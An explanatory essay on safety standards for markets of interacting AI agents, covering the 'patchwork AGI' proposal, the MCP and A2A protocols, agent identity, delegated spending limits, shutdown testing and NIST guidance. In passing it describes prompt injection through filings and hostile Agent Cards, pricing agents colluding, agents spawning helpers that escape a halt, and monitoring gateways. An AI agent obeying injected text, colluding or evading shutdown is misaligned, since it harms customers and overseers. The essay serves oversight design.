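# Technical standards and compliance regimes for agent economies

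## Why agents would need standards to enter a market

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools or instructing other agents. An agent economy is a set of linked digital markets in which agents belonging to different people and companies exchange services, data or money. Its technical standards are published, agreed requirements for the agents that take part and for the companies behind them. These standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a market's rules make them binding.

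*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by a group at Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues), argues that agents should have to meet minimum safety requirements before they may enter a market, and that independent private bodies could certify that they do. The paper's main concern is what many agents might do together.

### Patchwork AGI

The DeepMind group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single product, which its developer can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think it may first arrive as a patchwork, a network of less capable agents that is generally intelligent as a whole even though no single agent is. The agents would overcome the limits of any one model by passing each task to whichever agent has the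 right skill or tool.

The economic argument is that the best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and a market of specialists grows to serve them. The change to a patchwork AGI could be slow, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if somebody introduces better software for dividing up work. Either way, people might not notice it at once.

The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to find the trends, and agent A writes up the result. Together they can produce a financial analysis that, according to the paper, none of them could produce alone.

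Now suppose that a different company owns each of the four agents. C reads a figure in thousands as if it were in millions, so the report is wrong even though D's arithmetic is correct and A's summary is fluent. D's owner could test D for a month and find nothing to fix, because C made the error.

### Four layers of defence

In an earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) called markets of this kind "sandbox economies" and classified them by origin and permeability. People may build a sandbox economy on purpose, or it may grow up unplanned as they adopt agents. Its permeability is the degree to which it and the human economy outside can affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expected an unplanned and highly permeable economy unless somebody acts. As a warning, they cited the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute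 largely to automated trading.

*Distributional AGI Safety* describes a plan for a deliberately designed agent market, with controlled inputs and outputs and four layers of protection. The first layer, market design, sets the rules of trade, including activity logs, charges for harmful behaviour and automatic halts. The second, baseline agent safety, covers each agent individually, for instance whether an overseer can reliably stop it. The third, monitoring and oversight, means watching the running market for problems nobody predicted. The fourth, regulatory mechanisms, lies outside the market's code and includes legal liability, insurance, international agreements and, in section 3.4.2, "Standards and Compliance".

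The authors expect no single measure to suffice. They call the four layers together robust, provided that the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer misses one dangerous case in ten, independently of the others, one case in ten thousand gets past all four. But several of the proposed defences rely on certificates. Only certified agents may request high-stakes actions, and insurers are to set premiums partly by an agent's certified role. Wrong certificates would weaken those defences together, so a much larger share of dangerous cases would get through.

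### Standard, conformity assessment, certification, accreditation

The vocabulary comes from older industries, and a bicycle helmet can illustrate it. The standard is a published document that sets requirements such as how much of a blow may reach the head when the helmet drops onto an anvil. Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking a helmet against that document, including drop tests that the manufacturer runs in its own laboratory. Certification is a narrower term for an independent body's written statement that the helmet meets the standard. In accreditation, a recognised authority examines the certifying body and formally recognises it as competent to certify.

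A certified helmet meets the document and no more. If the document omits twisting blows, the certificate is no evidence about them.

### What section 3.4.2 proposes

The section begins with a call for standards of safety, interoperability and reporting. In the financial-report case, a safety standard might cover how well D resists malicious instructions hidden in a filing. An interoperability standard would set the format in which C passes figures to D, which existing protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) partly do. A reporting standard would specify what C's owner must disclose after the mix-up between thousands and millions.

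Interoperability and safety can conflict. Tomašev and colleagues write that the spread of communication protocols may drive agents' collective capability as much as their individual skills do. They warn that if connecting agents becomes almost free, the agent economy could outgrow its safety infrastructure. If they are right, adopting an interoperability standard without a safety standard would make the agent economy less safe.

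They also want standards to cover skills that agents do not yet have and the possible emergence of a patchwork AGI. This is difficult because a standard needs something to test. They suggest watching for several signs: groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, new collaborations that produce new abilities, and stable, tightly connected clusters of agents. These are properties of a running market, so an examiner testing a single agent cannot measure them. Periodic recertification, which they propose, would help when an individual agent changes, but not when the network changes and its agents stay the same.

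The section's boldest claim is that standards turn technical risks into financial ones, which insurers, investors and buyers can price. It comes from Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, a paper that shares an author with the DeepMind proposal, so the citation is not independent support. Tomei and colleagues write the value of an AI investment, adjusted for risk, as

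$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

where $E(X)$ is the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ the spread of possible returns and $\lambda$ the buyer's aversion to risk. Take a fund that expects to gain 100 from the four-agent service, and let $\lambda$ be 1. (The numbers are invented.) With no record of the agents' errors, the fund assumes a spread of 60 and values the service at 40. If test results and incident reports in a standard form justify a spread of 30, the value rises to 70, although the agents have not changed. An owner with a good record now has a reason to publish it.

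Poor information can also distort buyers' aversion. Tomei and colleagues model this as $\lambda(I) = \lambda_0 e^{sI}$, where $I$ is the gap between what the developer knows and what the buyer knows. If $s$ is positive, ignorance makes buyers too cautious; if $s$ is negative, it makes them reckless. Disclosure shrinks $I$ and moves $\lambda$ back towards $\lambda_0$, the buyer's aversion under full transparency. The model is a sketch, illustrated with assumed values of $s$.

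$E(X)$ is the buyer's private return, and as Tomei and colleagues point out, it leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately includes it. Harm from a runaway network of agents would fall largely on outsiders. A price can reflect that harm only if liability law, or a charge set by the market, makes the agents' owners pay for it. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone would protect society. Their seven suggested disclosures also concern the makers of large models, covering data sources, energy, computing budgets, intended behaviour, interpretability, open-source practice and adversarial testing. None covers what agents from several companies do together.

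For an agent market, Tomašev and colleagues want firms to disclose incidents, capability evaluations and resource use, with lighter duties for smaller firms because of the cost. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200 per cent rise in compliance costs takes a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7, which implies that the firm was already spending about a tenth of its revenue on compliance. But lighter duties for smaller firms fit badly with the patchwork hypothesis. If a two-person firm owns an agent that hundreds of other agents depend on for their calculations, the firm's size is a poor guide to the damage a fault could do. Scaling the duties to an agent's place in the network would make more sense, but somebody would first have to measure that place.

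For enforcement the authors look beyond central government to "regulatory markets", in which licensed private bodies compete to oversee agents and certify compliance.

### Does a network still outdo its best member?

The argument for an entry standard has three premises:

- Dangerous capability can arise from a network of agents, even if no member has it.
- Tests of agents one at a time can miss that capability.
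- A market can bind every participant by a common rule.

To support the claim about networks, the DeepMind group wrote that single agents cannot complete long tasks, and that most models' time horizon on software engineering was below three hours. The three-hour figure is out of date.

The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined the 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In March 2025 the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, was about 50 minutes.

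By January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The next Claude model reached about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In May METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported the headline figures in a news article, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: the best models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

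Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Multiplying task length by the same factor can therefore add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. The climb in time horizons from three hours to a working week is outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably reflects a large gain in ability.

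That gain weakens the economic case for a patchwork. B, C and D in the financial report differ mostly in their access to tools (search, document parsing, code execution), and one strong agent can have all three. Specialists may still be cheaper, as Tomašev and colleagues expect. But if a network only does more cheaply what the strongest single agent can already do, it has no new capability that a test could miss.

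Other evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. METR's older tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Faisal reports that models still fell short of people on newer tasks that call for judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use, though the best recent attempt came close. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 per cent reliability, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times the task length that OpenAI's internal data show, and 41 times the length that Google's show. Some of the difference may come from his method, which converts scores on a general capability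 index into METR's units.

Makers' models also still differ in their strengths, which a patchwork needs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A buyer with both kinds of work had a small reason to use both models.

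None of these figures compares a team with its best member. Weak judgement in single agents does not imply good judgement in a group of them. METR's measure is also of limited use here because it deliberately excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, which is where a large team of agents has the clearest advantage. The decisive experiment would give the same job and the same computing budget to a team and to its strongest agent alone.

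The claim that testing agents one at a time misses problems is better supported, at least for harmful behaviour short of AGI. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. Testing one algorithm alone could not reveal this, because it would have no other algorithm to coordinate with. An entry standard that includes tests of agents interacting could therefore be worth having even if patchwork AGI never appears.

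The best argument for a common rule is adverse selection. Safety checks use computing power and time, so a careful agent is slower and more expensive than a careless one, and buyers who cannot tell them apart will choose the careless one. A rule that applies to every agent removes that advantage. However, it reaches only agents that enter the market, and a company that runs a thousand copies of one model on its own servers doesn't need a market. Tomašev and colleagues also note in *Virtual Agent Economies* that permeability, the degree to which the agent economy is open to the human one, results from the actions of many parties and is not controlled by any one of them. If the unplanned economy they expect comes about, agents will trade in the ordinary human economy, where no market operator controls entry and only those bound by law or contract have to follow the standard.

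## How agents connect through MCP and A2A

Agents from different companies can already work together without anyone admitting them to a market. Two interoperability protocols (standards for the form and order of messages) have made this much easier. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent find another and give it tasks. In the financial-report example, A would hand the filing to C over A2A, and C would call its parsing software over MCP.

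### MCP: from an application to its tools

An MCP connection involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, which keeps the conversation and decides what the model may connect to. A server is a program that offers something the model can use, such as a document parser or a database. The host creates a separate client for each server. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. So the owner of C's parser would not learn through MCP what C had asked a database.

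MCP connections used to begin with a handshake, and every later request had to carry a session number issued by the server. The current version, released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), removes both. Each request now includes the protocol version and a list of what the client supports, so any copy of a server can answer it. A client can first send a discovery request to find out what a server offers.

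The client requests a list of tools from the server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a machine-readable schema of the arguments it accepts. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. The result may be text, an image or structured data, and the server may publish a second schema that its structured data must match. Servers can also offer files and other data directly, as "resources" that a client lists and reads. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person be able to refuse any call but does not require it, so an agent that calls tools without human supervision can still conform.

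Authorisation is optional too. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases it on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for letting one program use another service on somebody's behalf without having their password. It works roughly like this:

1. The client calls a protected server, which refuses and tells the client where to find its authorisation server.
2. The client sends the user there in a browser, and the user approves a limited set of permissions.
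3. The authorisation server issues an access token, a string that works as a temporary key.
4. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to that server.

The token is valid for only one server, and a server must reject tokens meant for another. If C's parser needs a permission the user has not granted, it can refuse the call and name the missing permission, and C's client can then request it.

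### A2A: from one agent to another

A2A standardises four objects, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide to the version that the project fixed in March 2026:

- An Agent Card is a file that describes an agent: who provides it, what skills it offers, where to send work and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work, with an identifier and a current state.
- A message is what the agents send each other, made up of text, files, links or structured data.
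- An artifact is what the task produces.

An agent normally publishes its card at a fixed path on its own web domain, so A can fetch C's card if it knows C's domain. A2A has no standard registry for looking C up. The card describes C's skills only through names, tags and example requests in ordinary language, so A's model has to infer whether C's "document parsing" covers the footnotes of a company filing.

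A task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It may pause because C needs more input or an authorisation. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and after that A cannot send it further messages. While C works, A can check the task's state periodically, hold a connection open for updates, or give C an address to post them to. C may answer a simple request with a plain message instead of creating a task, so a count of tasks will understate the work that passes between agents.

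By design, A learns nothing through A2A about C's tools, memory, model or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" as a principle, meaning that agents collaborate using what they declare and exchange, without sharing how they work inside. This suits companies that want to sell a service and keep its workings private, but it doesn't suit an examiner.

### One step of the financial report

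Suppose the filing gives revenue as 48,200 under the heading "in thousands of dollars", so the true figure is $48.2 million. As in the original example, C reads thousands as millions. The table shows simplified messages (the figures and the tool are invented).

| Step | Protocol | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|
| A fetches C's card | A2A | C's name and owner; a skill, "extract figures from filings"; an address for tasks; how to log in |
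| A sends C a request | A2A | A message identifier; "Extract revenue, in millions of dollars"; a link to the filing; A's access token |
| C reports progress | A2A | A task identifier; a context identifier that groups related tasks; the state "working" |
| C's client calls the parser | MCP | The method "call a tool"; the tool's name; the link to the filing; the protocol version; the client's name and capabilities |
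| The parser replies | MCP | The status "complete"; revenue 48,200; the heading "in thousands of dollars" |
| C returns its result | A2A | An artifact with revenue 48,200 and the unit "millions of dollars"; the state "completed" |

Every message in the table is well formed, but the last one is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A schema that only requires revenue to be a number would accept 48,200. The sample schema for a weather tool in MCP's documentation has the same gap. It requires a numerical temperature but mentions Celsius only in the description, so a server that returned 72 degrees Fahrenheit as 72 would pass.

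Now suppose that a market operator runs a gateway, a relay through which all the A2A messages pass, and can read their contents. The operator can learn:

- what C's owner claims about C;
- which agents deal with each other, when and how often;
- the wording of A's request, the stages of the task and the result;
- which tool C called and what came back, but only if C's MCP traffic also goes through the gateway.

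The operator cannot learn:

- what model C runs, or how it reached its answer;
- whether C used other tools by another route;
- reliably, which person the work is for;
- whether the figure is right, without going back to the filing.

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into two of these limits when they used A2A to connect parts of their own assistant. They write in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, but that they would choose A2A again.

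An operator who saw both the parser's reply and C's artifact could catch the error, because one has "thousands" where the other has "millions". But A2A does not cover the parser's reply, which passes between C and its own tool.

### What a conforming message proves

Conforming to a protocol shows that an agent's messages are well formed, not that the agent is safe, honest or competent. In the example, C is honest and incompetent, but a dishonest agent could also conform, because much of what the protocols carry is self-description. Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, the reference for MCP's Python library, describes a server's stated identity as "self-reported and unverified" and says developers must never use it for security. MCP servers can also attach annotations to their tools, which are hints about behavior such as whether a tool destroys data. A valid message can label a file-deleting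 tool harmless, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The same applies to Agent Cards. A2A now lets an owner sign a card so that a reader can detect later changes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes this as verifying identity. Ghumare's narrower reading, which I think is right, is that a valid signature protects the card's integrity, but A must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A card's descriptions also go into the reading agent's model, so a hostile card can include text meant to manipulate it.

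Many Agent Cards do not follow the required format. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory that grades published cards against version 1.0 of A2A, found that 258 of the 421 providers serving a card (61 per cent) conformed.

Security companies have scanned public MCP servers for a different kind of fault. Forkast reports that Trend Micro found 492 servers exposed to the network without authentication or encryption, which left 1,402 tools open to anyone. This count comes without a total, so it gives no rate. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and judged 36.7 per cent potentially vulnerable to a flaw that lets an outsider make the server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Some of these potential flaws may be harmless in practice, but even if three in four of the warnings were false, about one server in eleven would have the flaw. MCP requires servers to have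 proper access controls, but a test of message format would not reveal that they were missing.

Both protocols have conformance tests. The MCP project grades its software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* records that the Ruby kit reached the top tier with a pass rate of 100 per cent. A change to the MCP standard cannot become final until the test suite has a scenario for it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). For A2A, Ghumare recommends the A2A Inspector, which shows an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, and an Integration Testing Kit that the project runs on its own libraries.

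These are forms of conformity assessment that developers and the projects themselves carry out, but none is a certification programme. A perfect score for the Ruby kit is not evidence that the servers people build with it conform.

### Who controls the protocols

OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. OpenAI (2025) describes it as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and other widely used open-source software. Anthropic contributed MCP to the new foundation when it was founded.

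A2A arrived later. Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, where it is a "Growth Stage" project, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). By October the foundation had ten projects and 305 member organisations.

The foundation justifies this arrangement by arguing that competitors will build on a protocol only if none of them controls it. The foundation controls the text of the standards and how they change. It does not admit agents to a market or expel them, and even the owner of a careless agent can publish an Agent Card without permission.

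How far A2A has spread is hard to say. The foundation counts more than 150 organisations behind it and names live uses, including Huawei's phone assistant passing tasks to agents inside other apps. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, puts the number of AI firms using it at only 5 out of 22. Backing a standard commits a company to much less than running it. MCP is plainly more popular: Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives more than 400 million downloads of its development kits a month, four times the level at the start of the year. (Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so this is not a count of users.)

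### Does easy connection raise or lower the risk?

Tomašev and colleagues call protocols such as MCP and A2A a "critical enabler" of patchwork AGI. They argue that while agents are expensive to deploy and connect, the network stays sparse and general intelligence is less likely to emerge from it, so they warn about connection becoming nearly free.

Without a common protocol, each pair of agents needs its own connecting code. A hundred agents form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. With a common protocol, each agent implements the standard once, so doubling the number of agents only doubles the work. The number of pairs that an overseer might have to watch still roughly quadruples.

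Something similar has already happened on a small scale inside companies. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that developers typically connected a dozen MCP servers to their coding agents before the staff responsible for shared systems could ask about them.

A common protocol also makes oversight easier, because an overseer can write one monitoring program instead of thousands. Since July, MCP requests sent over the web must name their method and tool in headers, short labels that come before the content, so a gateway can block or record a call without reading the rest. The new version of MCP also documents how to attach trace identifiers, so an investigator can follow one job through several systems. Tomašev and colleagues rely on the same idea in their plan, which would let agents reach outside data only through vetted gateways.

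But the protocols leave most of this work to whoever runs the systems. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates MCP's built-in logging and points developers to general-purpose tools. Ghumare notes that when a request crosses from A2A into an agent that calls MCP servers, each layer keeps its own records. An analysis by the internet company Akamai, reported by SecurityWeek, concludes that the July changes make server developers and operators responsible for many security decisions that the protocol used to enforce.

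A single company can deal with this because it owns the gateway and can make its staff use it. Between companies, A's owner cannot make C's owner send parser calls through any gateway. Connections spread because they benefit both parties, whereas shared logs mostly benefit others, so easier connection probably raises the risk by default. A market operator could reverse that by requiring participants to have their traffic logged as a condition of entry. It would then have both messages needed to catch C's mistake.

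## What an agent would have to prove before entry

A market operator runs an agent market and decides which agents may enter. If it logs all traffic, it can see that C turned thousands into millions. To act on this, it must also know who owns C, whether anyone can stop C, and what the owner has disclosed about earlier mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to settle much of this before an agent first trades.

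### Who answers for the agent

One proposal would give every agent a permanent, unforgeable identifier, such as a public key, in a central directory that nobody can tamper with. A public key is one of two mathematically linked keys. The agent's owner publishes it and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but not to forge one.

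The market must also verify the legal identity of the person or company that owns the agent, and tie that identity to the key. Tomašev and colleagues make this a condition of entry and extend it to agents that other agents create. If C starts a helper to read footnotes, the helper needs a traceable owner too. An agent's reputation, registered role and penalties all depend on the same identifier. If an agent breaches trust, the operator could revoke its credentials and freeze any assets deposited as security.

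Authentication means establishing who is calling. The operator sends C a random number, C signs it, and the operator checks the signature against the key in the directory. Authorisation means deciding what the caller may do, such as reading filings but not making payments. Delegation means passing on some of one's authority, as when a customer lets A commission a report and A lets C open the filing.

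A valid signature links an agent to an owner the operator can hold responsible, but it doesn't prove what software the agent is running. The owner could replace the model and keep the key, and the agent would still pass the signature check. The link to the owner also has a weakness, because an expelled owner may be able to register a new company and come back.

Ordinary practice is a long way from this. In its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, so a service may be unable to tell the agent from the person. Developers also give agents long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who gets hold of them, and leave those keys in configuration files and logs.

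NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it, which is close to what the DeepMind group proposes. Many of the tools for this already exist. SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs their own identities, and OAuth, which MCP already uses for authorisation, cover many uses inside a company. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a program prove that it holds a private key when it presents an access token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

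NIST's formal work on the subject is at an early stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper, published in February as a draft for comment. Its questions are basic, such as how a company might identify agents on its own systems and what standards already exist for managing their access. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project does not aim to identify or manage outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. A market operator has to deal with those outside agents. C's owner could use the results to keep track of C, but A's owner would still have no way to check who C was.

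On 27 October NIST published a second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST had said in its August post that the next one would cover principles of identity and authorisation for durable designs. Blog posts create no requirements, and NIST plans formal publications later.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry document on the same problem, reached version 1.0 in March. But Forkast's *Agent Identity*, a trade-press glossary, reports that no jurisdiction has issued a ratified standard specifically for agent identity. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that the US government lacks a common system even for its own agents.

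An operator could tie a key to a legal owner using Verifiable Credentials, a general format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body. An issuer signs a statement about somebody, the holder presents it, and the recipient checks the signature. For example, a company registry could sign a statement that a certain key belongs to C's owner. The operator would still have to decide which registries to trust.

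### Authority that passes from agent to agent

Delegated authority is the limited power to act that a person or company gives to an agent. It should shrink, or at least not grow, each time an agent passes it on. If the customer lets A read filings but not send email, A cannot let C send email, and C cannot let its helper do so.

Money is harder, because separate limits add up. Suppose the customer lets A spend $20 and A authorises B, C and D to spend up to $10 each (the figures are invented). Every individual limit is below A's, so a check of any one link finds nothing wrong, yet together the three can spend $30. If the customer's limit is $L$ and A gives agent $i$ a limit of $b_i$, the check at each link is $b_i \le L$, but the customer needs

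$$\sum_i b_i \le L$$

B, C and D belong to three different companies, so somebody has to keep a running total across all three. Any limit on a quantity, such as the number of records a job may copy, needs the same kind of total.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, has done the most relevant technical work. Its Rich Authorization Requests let a program ask for a precise permission ("pay this seller up to $10") instead of a broad one ("payments"). Its work on Transaction Tokens, which NIST described in August as still exploratory, would pass details of the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that each could narrow it. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, another IETF effort, concerns the identity of programs that work across several systems.

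None of this is an agreed method yet. Forkast calls multi-step delegation the hardest open problem in agent identity, with no ratified solution by mid-2026. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists "recursive delegation" in changing networks of agents among the cases authorisation must handle.

A reader who commented on NIST's August post noted that work can drift from what the customer wanted even when every identity in the chain is known and every permission is valid, because an agent may switch tools, hand over to another agent or find a different route to the goal. Narrower permissions limit the drift, but nobody can write a permission that captures what the customer meant.

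### Consent to a payment

When an agent buys something, the seller wants evidence that a person agreed to the purchase. In October 2025, Visa released a protocol for agent payments that Forkast describes as the first commercial use of cryptographic agent identity in payments. The protocol helps a seller recognise a genuine agent, but recognising the agent does not show that the customer approved the particular purchase.

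The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on ways to prove that a customer consented to an agent's payment. It is also looking at ways to issue agents with authenticators (keys or devices that prove identity) bound to a user's identity, work that NIST described in August as "still in early phases". A simple proof of consent would be a short record, signed by the customer's phone, that authorizes the purchase of one financial report for at most $20 before Friday. The seller and the bank would compare each charge with the record and could refuse a charge of $200. If the customer later denied agreeing to a charge of $18, the bank would have the signature as evidence.

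The bank could also stop an agent from exceeding its spending limit by buying from several sellers. Three sellers who each saw the same record of a $20 limit might each accept a $10 charge, for a total of $30, but all three charges reach the customer's account, where the bank can add them up. Other kinds of delegated authority usually have no single place where every use can be counted.

A signature cannot prove that the customer read the record. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people whose agents constantly ask for permission learn to click "allow" without looking. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login requests until the victim approves one. As one way to ask less often, NIST points to approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. A person can read one plan more carefully than fifty requests, but has to foresee more when approving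 it.

### Whether anyone can stop it

Knowing who owns an agent is of little use if the owner cannot control it, so Tomašev and colleagues want common standards for robustness against manipulation. They also want authorised overseers to be able to stop a single action or the whole agent, and to restart it safely after a false alarm. Some overseers may have to be automated, because people react too slowly. Each agent should run in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and enter the market only after passing local safety checks. They concede that strict containment may not be fully achievable for an individual agent.

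Stopping one agent in a network is not enough. If somebody halts A, C may keep parsing the filing, and C may have started a helper at a fifth company. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every process that an agent has started or delegated. Each owner can list its own agent's processes, but compiling the full list requires every owner to share theirs.

Proving that a shutdown is reliable takes many trials. Suppose a standard required a stop command to fail less than once in a thousand attempts. If an agent stops every time in $n$ independent trials, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence, so its owner would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If C's owner tested it alone but C now starts helpers at other companies, the operator can infer little from those trials about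 whether the helpers will stop.

In February 2026 NIST started a programme from which such a standard might come. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) has three pillars:

- NIST hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on, while trying to keep the United States in the lead at international standards bodies.
- NIST works to reduce barriers to interoperable agent protocols, and the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source ones.
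- NIST researches agent authentication and identity, and develops security evaluations that can inform protocol design and let consumers compare agents.

Security evaluations could test resistance to manipulation, but no pillar mentions shutdown or containment. The stated aim is wide and confident adoption. The second pillar makes agents easier to connect, and the DeepMind group expects easier connection to raise the risk if safety work lags.

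NIST promised research, guidelines and other deliverables "in the months ahead" in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It also invited comments on agent security and planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries. The identity posts of August and October fit the third pillar, though they continue a concept paper that NIST published before the Initiative began. They do not yet provide a test that an operator could require an agent to pass.

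The NIST centre behind the Initiative has changed its name. In February it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but an October document calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The likely reason is an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies have adopted the new term unevenly, and some still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The new term does not imply superhuman ability, since the October definition of a "super intelligence agent" fits what most people call an AI agent.

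That October document is the closest official match to the DeepMind group's safety requirements. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies advise companies to:

- give an agent only the access that its task needs;
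- send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible to approved destinations only;
- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly;
- verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume;
- restrict communication between agents to intended channels, to prevent unauthorised coordination.

They also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses. The introduction does not mention the Initiative, so the document is weak evidence of the Initiative's progress.

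An operator could turn several of these practices into entry requirements, but would have to set the thresholds for passing. For example, the agencies want mechanisms that act "rapidly" but don't specify how fast. They also wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that the practices may apply to companies that deploy them.

The agencies' definition of a "control incident" leaves larger gaps for a market. The term covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set by the company running the agent. If D breaks into a database, that counts when D acts on its own initiative, but not when it follows an instruction an attacker hid in a filing, because the agencies count the attacker's text as an instruction. The second case may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition therefore mostly leaves out resistance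 to manipulation, the DeepMind group's first safety requirement.

The definition of a control incident can also miss harm caused by a group of agents. It allows for more than one agent, but measures their conduct against the limits their operator set. If several companies' pricing agents drift into collusion while each follows its own company's rules, customers lose money, but by this definition no control incident has occurred. To cover such cases, the market would need its own limits on what agents may do together.

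### What the owner has to disclose

Tomašev and colleagues propose reporting standards for every agent, model and tool, along with shared hubs for reports of vulnerabilities and incidents. Only vetted people and designated monitoring systems could read the reports, because a list of unfixed faults would help attackers.

Agents would also keep a record of their actions and decisions that nobody could alter undetected. Each entry would include a hash of the previous entry (a short code calculated from its contents), so a changed entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next one. In the financial-report case, D's owner could use the record to show that the revenue figure was already wrong when it arrived. But the record would also preserve false entries, so it could show what C reported but not whether C had read the filing correctly.

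The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that most of their developers share little information about safety and evaluations, so an operator that relied on published documents would often have nothing to compare. The operator could instead make disclosure a condition of entry, as stock exchanges do for companies that want to list their shares.

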